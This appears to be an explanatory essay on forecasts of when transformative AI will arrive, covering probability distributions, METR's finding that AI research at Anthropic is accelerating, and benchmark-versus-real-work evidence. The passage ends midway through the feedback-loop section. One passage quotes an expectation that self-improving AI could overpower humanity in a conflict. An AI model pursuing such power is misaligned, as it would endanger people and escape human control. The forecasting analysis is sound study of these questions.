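# Should forecasters give probabilities or take sides on when transformative AI will arrive?

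## What a forecast of AI timelines contains

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a specified level of ability or influence. Officials drafting policy, foundations deciding what to fund and students considering a doctorate all have reason to ask for one, but forecasters have to work from mixed evidence. In November 2026, for instance, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. But Anthropic redacted the most important data behind the estimate, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

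Forecasters who look at evidence of this kind disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive. They also disagree about how to answer the question. Some give probabilities, some say "soon" or "not soon", and some decline to answer. These disagreements are separate, because people with the same expectations about AI can report them differently, and forecasters who all publish careful probabilities can still be twenty years apart on the date.

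Any forecast depends on which kind of AI it is about. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI at least as capable as people across nearly all cognitive tasks. The two may arrive at different times, because transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin (2026) that even a superintelligent system fresh from a data centre might need six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to perform at a senior level.

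Neither "transformative AI" nor "AGI" has a precise boundary. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought in early 2026, Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can sensibly plan for the cloud from the valley, but once inside they can't say at which step they entered it. He notes that a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that the best existing systems already counted as AGI. Most forecasters therefore define their own threshold, and a forecast date means little without it.

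### Reading one distribution

A forecaster can give a probability distribution, which spreads probability over all possible arrival dates, including "never", and adds up to one. Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution is a useful example because he publishes it in detail, yet the public associates him with a single year. He runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which an "intelligence explosion", a runaway cycle of AI systems improving AI systems, begins in 2027.

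In early 2026, Kokotajlo was forecasting when an AI system would be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Ord reprints the curve of likelihood by year, which climbs steeply to a peak in 2028 and then falls slowly, with a tail that runs past the middle of the century.

The peak is the mode, the single most likely date. Kokotajlo put only a 27% chance on the system arriving by then, leaving 73% for later or never. The median is the date by which arrival is 50% likely, which was 2030 on his curve. The 80% interval runs from the date by which arrival is 10% likely to the date by which it is 90% likely, and his ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. On a symmetrical curve with one peak, the mode and the median would coincide. Kokotajlo's median is later than his mode because his curve has a long tail to the right, since AI could arrive at most four years before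 the median but decades after it.

Suppose a minister asks Kokotajlo, in early 2026, for the date. "2028" is an accurate report of his mode, although he thinks the system will probably not have arrived by then. "2030" is an accurate report of his median, but Ord worries that almost everyone would hear "four years" as "between three and five". Ord splits the curve by US presidential term and finds 28% for the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Kokotajlo's median at the time fell in December 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Subtracting 28% from 50% leaves about 22% for the two years between those dates, so "three to five years" covers less than a quarter of the probability in his forecast.

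The third possible answer is "no idea". Ord imagines a policymaker who, after hearing the whole curve explained, replies that it could happen next year or six presidential terms from now, so Kokotajlo must have no idea. Ord calls this a pretty good summary, and a much better one than "four years", though he grants that it understates what the curve contains. Someone with literally no idea could not say that the next presidential term was nearly three times as likely as the one after.

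Journalists have confused these measures. When *AI 2027* appeared, 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, and his median had already moved to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained this at the time and acknowledged that the team kept the year partly because it "would be annoying to change". Nine months later, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other newspapers reported that he had pushed his date back. The AI Futures Project complained that they had compared his old mode with a different kind of figure, the output of the group's computer model with every input set to a colleague's median. Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

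Whether such percentages deserve trust depends on the forecaster's calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Predictions made with 90% confidence, for example, should come true nine times out of ten (Understanding AI, *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, 2025). Transformative AI will arrive at most once, so checking a forecaster's calibration requires a long run of other forecasts whose outcomes are already known. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, count the lack of such forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

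Kokotajlo has since moved his median earlier, by about a year and a half in April (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), and the AI Futures Project made a further small move in the same direction over the summer. On 10 November, he and his colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that the expert-level system would arrive before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Even the bottom of that range is above the 28% Kokotajlo had earlier given for the longer period to January 2029. The November figures assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The group had left that condition unclear until the summer, so a little of the shift may come from a change in the question.

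### Five forms of answer

A forecaster who is asked "when?" can give a year, a distribution, a range of probabilities, a stance, or no view.

The simplest forecast gives only a year. *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Benaich scored last year's ten predictions, marking two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), points out that the AGI prediction is the only one without a definition, which makes it hard to see how anyone could score it in a year's time. Readers also have to guess whether 2027 is the most likely year, the median or a near certainty.

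A distribution removes the second kind of guesswork, but few people publish the whole curve. Many give one point on it. For example, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in late November 2026, according to Inc. Russia.

Other forecasters may think the evidence does not support a single number. They can say that the chance of AGI by a certain year is between, for example, 20% and 60%, and refuse to narrow it further. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. It differs from an 80% interval, which is a range of dates from one precise distribution. It also differs from a spread of opinion. When co-authors publish a range, as Lifland and his colleagues did with "35–65%", it may mean only that each of them has a different precise number.

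A stance is a public commitment to "short" or "long" timelines, or to a named year, without a stated probability. People with short timelines think transformative AI is likely within a few years, while those with long timelines think it will likely take a decade or more. The boundary is loose, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* counts a median of 2031 as short. The same person can take a stance and publish probabilities at nearly the same time. Announcing the November post, Kokotajlo wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Mother Jones quoted that sentence at the top of its story. Anyone who read only the sentence saw a named year, without the models and percentages on the page the announcement linked to.

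Finally, a forecaster can decline to give a view. Sarma and colleagues come close to this. They endorse no forecast, and they advise officials to treat forecasts as scenarios worth preparing for, much as defence planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is.

A forecaster who says "we don't know" when transformative AI will arrive can mean that they have no probabilities to give, or that their probabilities are spread over a wide range of dates. Ord means the second, which is still a forecast. He gives transformative AI about a 10% chance of arriving within three years, 20% within five and 50% by 2038, with a 10% chance that it takes more than a century or never arrives. He reckons a book takes about five years to have any real influence, so a 20% chance that AI arrives first leaves the project with 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Someone who gives no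 probabilities can't make this calculation, and nobody can later score their accuracy.

### Forecasts as of late 2026

The forecasts below were made in very different ways. Metaculus is an online platform that pools predictions from anyone who enters one, about 1,900 people in this case. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the panel's latest figures on AGI. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI and of the company Mechanize, is among the best-known advocates of long timelines.

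| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Central estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, in Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers good enough that a company would choose them over the best human team, barring a deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 | Not given as a range |
| AI Futures Project, in Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, on the same condition | 35–65% before 2028 | Not given as a range |
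| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | "First general AI system", including robotic skills | Median November 2030 | 25% by March 2028, 75% by October 2036 |
| Toby Ord, in Wiblin and Forethought | July 2026 (spread from early 2026) | AI able to take over the world if it wanted to, and at least doubling the pace of science and technology | Median 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Ege Erdil, in Forethought | As reported in early 2026 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 | Not reported |
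| Expert panel, in Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI that outdoes a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | If so, 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |

The dates in the fourth column are not all for the same event. The Metaculus question, whose wording appears in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a single unified system that can pass a two-hour test in which judges try to expose it as a machine. The system must also have robotic abilities, such as assembling a car from written instructions, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026*. The AI Futures Project's events involve no robots. The Metaculus median for a "weakly general" system, a less demanding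 target, is September 2027.

The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which depends on businesses putting the machines to work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists several other things people may mean by timelines, including when AI takes over AI research and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

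The expert panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the panellists gave an 80% chance. (Strictly, they were forecasting when most of them would agree that AGI had arrived.) Factoring in that 80%, they put about 40% on AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their overall median falls between those years. The superforecasters on the panel gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier conditional median, 2047.

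The dates in the second column also matter, because forecasts can change quickly. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reported a Metaculus median of 2033 in February 2026, and around June the median was still February 2033. Within a few months it had moved more than two years earlier. The expert panel answered in the spring, before that move and before METR's report on Anthropic, so some of its members would presumably give earlier dates today. New evidence has not ended the disagreement among forecasters, though. After the METR report, Eli Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, while Mowshowitz, who had read the same report, still put the chance of one in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

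Even the later dates in the table would have looked early not long ago. The policy researcher Helen Toner, cited by Forethought, observed in 2025 that before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, "short" timelines meant ten to 20 years and "long" ones meant no sign of AGI for at least 30. By 2025, she said, many firm believers in long timelines expected human-level AI in ten or 20 years.

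## The case that transformative AI is near

People who expect transformative AI within a few years tend to make the same argument. AI systems can do longer and harder tasks every year, and the trend is fairly steady. AI companies now use those systems to build their successors, which speeds up the trend. Nobody has found anything that would stop this soon. AI that can do AI research without people is therefore probably a few years away, and it would quickly produce systems better than people at almost everything else.

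The argument is old, but until recently the claim about AI research rested largely on AI companies' reports about themselves. On 5 November 2026, METR published an outside investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, and several well-known forecasters brought their dates forward. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Mother Jones, which collected this and similar remarks, reported that most people in the AI safety community still thought the most extreme risks were a few years away rather than a few months.

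The steps of the argument have different kinds of support. Evaluators have measured the growth in what AI systems can do, and METR has measured how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Estimates of how much of that improvement is due to AI rest on judgement, as does the claim that no obstacle is close. The predicted dates come from extending recent trends.

### The trend in capabilities

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Researchers first time people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, most of them in software, then give the same tasks to an AI model and record how often it succeeds. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so the researchers fit an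 S-shaped curve in which the chance of success falls as the logarithm of the human time rises. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a co-author of the 2025 paper, discusses Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model with a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means the model has about an even chance of completing one of METR's tasks that would take a skilled person that long. The model itself may not work for that long, and people shouldn't give it every job that takes a person five hours.

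In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it has since been doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, which is about tenfold growth per year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The doubling time has been getting shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at roughly 210 days over the longer history, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. METR's latest figure works out to about 110 days. Turning the trend into an arrival date takes further assumptions, and small changes in them can move the date by years.

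Measuring the trend is becoming harder as models improve. The method needs tasks that models fail as well as tasks they complete, as Timothy B. Lee (2026) discusses in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Without failures, researchers can't tell at what task length a model's success rate starts to fall. Once horizons pass a working day, the tasks a model is likely to fail take a skilled person days, and someone has to do them to set the human time. METR added longer tasks for its November update, so the 27-hour figure and the one-hour figure from March 2025 come from slightly different tests.

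A more basic worry is that most of METR's tasks have answers a computer can check. AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. This works best where software can tell success from failure, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

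METR therefore included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so this weakness may be temporary. But a forecaster who wants to know when AI can run a research programme would learn more from the test-design task than from another year of coding results.

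Sceptics such as Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argue that work inside companies is much messier than benchmark tasks and that AI is improving at it more slowly. But sales, like the benchmarks, suggest rapid progress. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so their combined growth rate would rise even if neither company grew any faster than before.

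### AI that speeds up AI research

The case that transformative AI will arrive in the next few years depends on AI speeding up its own development. If capabilities only continued on their existing trend, many forecasters would expect it to take longer. The first evidence of this speedup came from AI companies.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since counting lines ignores their quality. At OpenAI, agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* acknowledged that the results varied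 a lot with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated in a note giving his own views that an eightfold increase in code would multiply a researcher's output by only about 2.8 if AI gave no help with the rest of the work. He assumed that output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking and planning experiments, and that each took about half the working day before AI. Under a standard economic model, output then rises by the square root of the increase in code.

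Kwa then tested the estimate under different assumptions. It barely changed whether he assumed that researchers treat code and other work as substitutes or that they need both together. Assuming that AI helps less with the most important code lowered it to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses nearly twice as many lines as a person for the same function, the estimate drops to around two. He settled on about 2.5 as a central guess.

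AI assistance speeds up researchers but doesn't increase the large amounts of computing power, or compute, that they need for training runs and experiments, so they still have to wait for computers. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of progress equals the researchers' speed-up raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in compute raised to the power 0.45. If compute stays fixed, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. They would need to be 3.5 times as productive to double the pace.

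METR investigated how fast the models were improving. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic's internal records. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on compute, staffing and AI use, and they interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team did not ask to try the unreleased models.

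The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models matter a great deal to this finding. Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a person who saw only public models could have argued that there was a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and no lasting change of pace.

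The interval understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it allows for error in each model's score but not for the way METR set up the analysis. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when the data include models from other companies, a result Lorica (2026) highlights in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. Only the first explanation weakens the case for an acceleration.

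Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times as fast would not surprise them. They based this on all their evidence, including some they could not publish. Some of the team disagreed with the conclusion.

METR had reasons to find even a doubling surprising. Research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out, and much of past progress came from using more compute. If a company suddenly speeds up, one of its inputs has probably increased a lot. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup at Anthropic, so the remaining explanations are more staff, better ideas or help from AI.

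METR guesses that AI accounts for "perhaps" 80% of the current acceleration, with other causes playing a large part in late 2025. This is the weakest number in the report, and the argument for near arrival depends on it more than on any other. If Anthropic sped up mainly by hiring good people, the speedup won't reinforce itself the way help from AI might. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. Another said people used to skip an experiment if the code took a day or two to write and now try many more ideas, which does sound like an effect of AI.

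Employees' reports of their own productivity don't settle the matter. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that in informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure from a few months earlier. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, a true twelvefold gain across the company would make progress almost four times as fast, which is more than METR found by any method. So either staff exaggerate, or they gain that much on only part of their work.

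There is good reason to suspect that people exaggerate how much AI helps them. Kwa recalls an earlier METR trial in which software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a wider survey that METR published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI doubled the value of their work, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

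Readers can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" to go faster. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

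METR's incentives partly determine how much to discount the findings for this. It took no payment from Anthropic, but it needs the company's cooperation for future access. One team member was offered a job by Anthropic during talks with the company and declined, and METR had a colleague review that person's work. On the other hand, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, and its conclusions were less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's own. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the same document that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

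In a companion review of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought those models had plausibly already passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

There is fair evidence that one leading company has sped up, but weaker evidence that AI is the main reason. Figures from a second company, OpenAI, show agents taking on more research work there, but don't measure how much faster its models are improving as a result.

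### Possible bottlenecks

Something that AI doesn't speed up can limit an acceleration in AI progress. METR considered four possible bottlenecks: a lack of new algorithmic ideas, too little compute for training, too little compute for experiments, and a shortage of data. It saw no evidence that any of them would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months.

METR was "not confident" in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed information came in. Anthropic redacted much of the analysis, so outsiders can test this part of the case less than any other. The finding also covers only one year. It bears directly on a forecast for 2027, but someone who expects transformative AI around 2032 has to assume that no bottleneck appears in the five years after that.

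Compute is the obvious potential bottleneck in AI research, since even quick experiments need machines to run on, but its supply is growing fast. Kwa notes that the compute available for AI is tripling each year, and under Greenblatt's rule of thumb this alone multiplies the effective input to research by about 1.6 a year. With AI also making researchers more productive, both inputs would rise at once. A shortage of chips or electricity would weaken this argument, because compute would grow more slowly while researchers kept getting faster.

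Human judgement may be a tighter limit. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of model training. For now, AI mostly helps people do research that people have chosen. Anthropic's researchers described early signs of more independent work, and METR expects such work to play a larger part soon. If choosing the right experiments turns out to be much harder to automate than running them, people will remain the slow part of the process, and each further gain in coding will add less to the pace of research.

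### From a faster pace to a date

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published the most detailed attempt to turn it into a forecast. Lifland and colleagues mainly forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the best human team working without AI.

They start from METR's estimates that the pace of progress has doubled and that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. They infer that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.74.) They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. By Greenblatt's rule, researchers would have to be about 2.6 times as productive to speed up progress that much.

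The figure was far above what the group had expected. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance in Daniel Kokotajlo's version of the group's computer model, which was the most aggressive version. The figure was even five months ahead of the fictional schedule in *AI 2027*. The group then used six methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive.

| Method | What the group extends into the future | Date for a SAR |
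|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rise in AI's skill at judging which research is worth doing, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports | The exponential growth in how much researchers say AI boosts their work | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The changing share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Boost per point of capability | The growing gain in research productivity from each extra point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
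| Tom Davidson's toy model | A loop in which AI improves AI software, with no need for more chips | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | Median February 2027 |

Five of the six methods point to 2027, but they are not independent, because at least three use Anthropic's internal data or METR's interpretation of it. If the true acceleration at Anthropic is closer to 1.3 than to 2, several of the dates move later together. The sixth method gives 2028. It uses self-reports, which Lifland and colleagues acknowledge may be too optimistic, but it also assumes exponential growth, which they think may be too cautious.

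The simpler methods leave out the feedback central to the argument. For example, the straight-line projection for research taste assumes that progress continues at its recent pace without speeding up as AI takes over more of the work. Proponents therefore consider 2027 a cautious estimate. But it is cautious only if the recent pace lasts, and METR could not rule out that part of it came from causes that won't continue, such as a burst of hiring, or from comparison with an unusually slow earlier period.

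The filtered model does include the feedback. The group's model simulates many futures, each with different values for uncertain quantities, such as how much compute limits research. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In the typical remaining run, AI already matched a median human researcher's taste in September 2026, and a SAR arrived in February 2027.

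They then discarded runs that did not also show a speed-up of about 1.2 times in May 2026, which moved the predicted dates later. Discarding simulations that conflict with new evidence is a sensible way to update a forecast, but it works less well when that evidence was very unlikely under the model, because the few remaining runs may match it for the wrong reasons. The group looked for the source of its model's error but reached no firm conclusion. It published quickly because it thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain mistakes, though probably none that would undermine the overall result.

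After weighing all six methods, every forecaster in the group expected a SAR to arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of one before 2029. The group's 35–65% chance of AI that outdoes top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 also depends on what automated researchers would achieve in the months after they arrive. No company has such researchers yet, so this part of the forecast is based only on modelling and judgement.

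Others accept the evidence but draw a softer conclusion. Mowshowitz points out that with exponential growth, small differences in acceleration can lead to dramatic differences in timing. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if the companies did not slow down and still had nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. His view allows for much more delay than "2027" suggests, but still puts most of the probability within a few years.

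Even a SAR would not by itself be transformative AI. People who think transformative AI is near expect it to follow soon after, because a company with automated researchers could use them to improve every other AI ability. Cotra expects the systems produced by this feedback loop to be able to develop new weapons very quickly and to overpower humanity in a conflict. Systems that powerful could be transformative without businesses adopting them. If the loop produces less powerful systems, the date of transformative AI depends on how fast people put AI to use, which none of the six methods estimates.

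The group's dates also leave out a deliberate slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September 2026. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump opposed it. Lifland and colleagues want to go further, with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Someone could accept their whole argument and still forecast a later date because they expect companies or governments to act on it.

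## The case that transformative AI is further off

Most people who expect transformative AI later accept that AI is improving very quickly, but doubt that progress on difficult work, in AI research or in the wider economy will be as fast as forecasts for 2027 require. Some argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in a real job. Others think AI helps too little with AI research to make progress keep accelerating. Others think extremely capable systems are possible but that businesses and institutions will take decades to reorganise around them.

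These arguments support delays of different lengths. If AI is worse at real work than benchmarks suggest but is improving just as fast, the gap may delay transformative AI by only a year or two. A weak feedback loop could delay it until well into the 2030s. Slow adoption could delay it past 2040, even if AI companies meet all their technical goals.

### Benchmarks and real work

In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates for its agents on research tasks that its staff had given them, sorted by how long each task would take a person. Google DeepMind published a similar chart the next month. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, used both to check the benchmark trend.

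In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimated the 80% time horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, at about nine minutes for Google DeepMind. For OpenAI it was about 16 minutes, after he allowed for unclear or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools. He then estimated what METR's benchmark would predict, using a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The predictions were 33 times the real figure for OpenAI and 41 times the real figure for Google DeepMind. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshot by a factor of more than 100.

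Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks. It measures how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. A five-hour task on the benchmark could take an expert at OpenAI half an hour. But even the full tenfold correction would leave the predictions three or four times too long.

A fixed gap wouldn't delay transformative AI by much. Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings, which is 18 months at METR's recent pace of one every 3.6 months. Even a hundredfold gap takes only about seven doublings, as Naam acknowledges, or roughly two years. His case for a much later date therefore also depends on real-world performance growing more slowly. He found that from June to October, the 80% task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

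OpenAI's results for longer tasks suggest faster growth. In October, its agents succeeded more often at four-to-eight-hour tasks (35%) than they had at two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23%). The length of task they could complete 23% of the time had therefore more than doubled in seven months. In October, success fell by 11 points between the two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks. If it keeps falling by that much each time the length doubles, the agents would have reached 23% on tasks of about 12 hours. That would be two doublings in seven months, close to METR's pace. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI found that its researchers gave the agents harder kinds of work as the year went on.

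Both trends can hold because the agents fail fairly often even at short tasks. In a September essay for the blog Noahpinion, Naam pointed out that OpenAI's agents succeeded without human help on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If many of those failures, such as misreading an instruction, have little to do with task length, the 80% mark will barely move while models learn to handle much longer jobs.

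The success rate a forecaster should use depends on how easily someone can catch an agent's mistakes. An agent that has to complete ten steps in a row, with an 80% chance of success at each, will finish only about 11% of the time. That is a serious problem for a system meant to run a research programme alone. But if a person or another program can easily check each step and have the agent try again, an agent that succeeds half the time can be very useful.

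OpenAI's agents still depended on people for much of their success. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed in the first part of 2026 involved at least one human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that between August and October, the agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks, but only 43% of tasks building research infrastructure.

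Epoch AI ran a smaller test with stricter marking, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two of Anthropic's Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Against the employee standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, so their scores there did not reflect a large difference in usefulness.

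The kinds of mistakes models make also matter for forecasts. On Epoch's research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better human work. A system that can't recognise better work will struggle to improve its own, however long it runs.

R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (2026) describes a test in which a group of academics found similar weaknesses. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days and $3,000 to answer each. The researchers who had written the papers then reviewed the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they chose poor experiments and kept working on unpromising ideas. Neither attempt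 used half its budget. The test covered only two papers, the reviewers had their own answers to the same questions, and Anthropic has since replaced the main model tested.

In a survey, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute in one question and 40% of its staff in another. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that the agents are only useful for 16-minute jobs.

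80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Some of the best attempts to measure it use a simulated vending machine business and a real café with AI managers. The existing evidence is a good reason to add a year or two to a forecast that relies on benchmarks. To add a decade, a forecaster would also have to believe that judgement will be much harder for AI to learn than coding, and the tests haven't run long enough to show whether this is true.

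### The strength of the feedback loop

AI's help with AI research can lead to runaway progress only if each improvement contributes enough to the next. Naam calculated in his September essay that this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

As a simplified example, suppose that each unit of improvement in AI helps researchers produce some further improvement. If the further improvement is also one unit, the loop sustains itself, and if it is more, progress accelerates. A loop 5 times too weak to sustain itself returns only 0.2 units, which produce another 0.04, then 0.008, and so on, for a total of 1.25 units including the first. With a loop 10 times too weak, the total is 1.11. AI would then add 11% to 25% to the progress that people and computers were making anyway, a useful gain but far short of an explosion.

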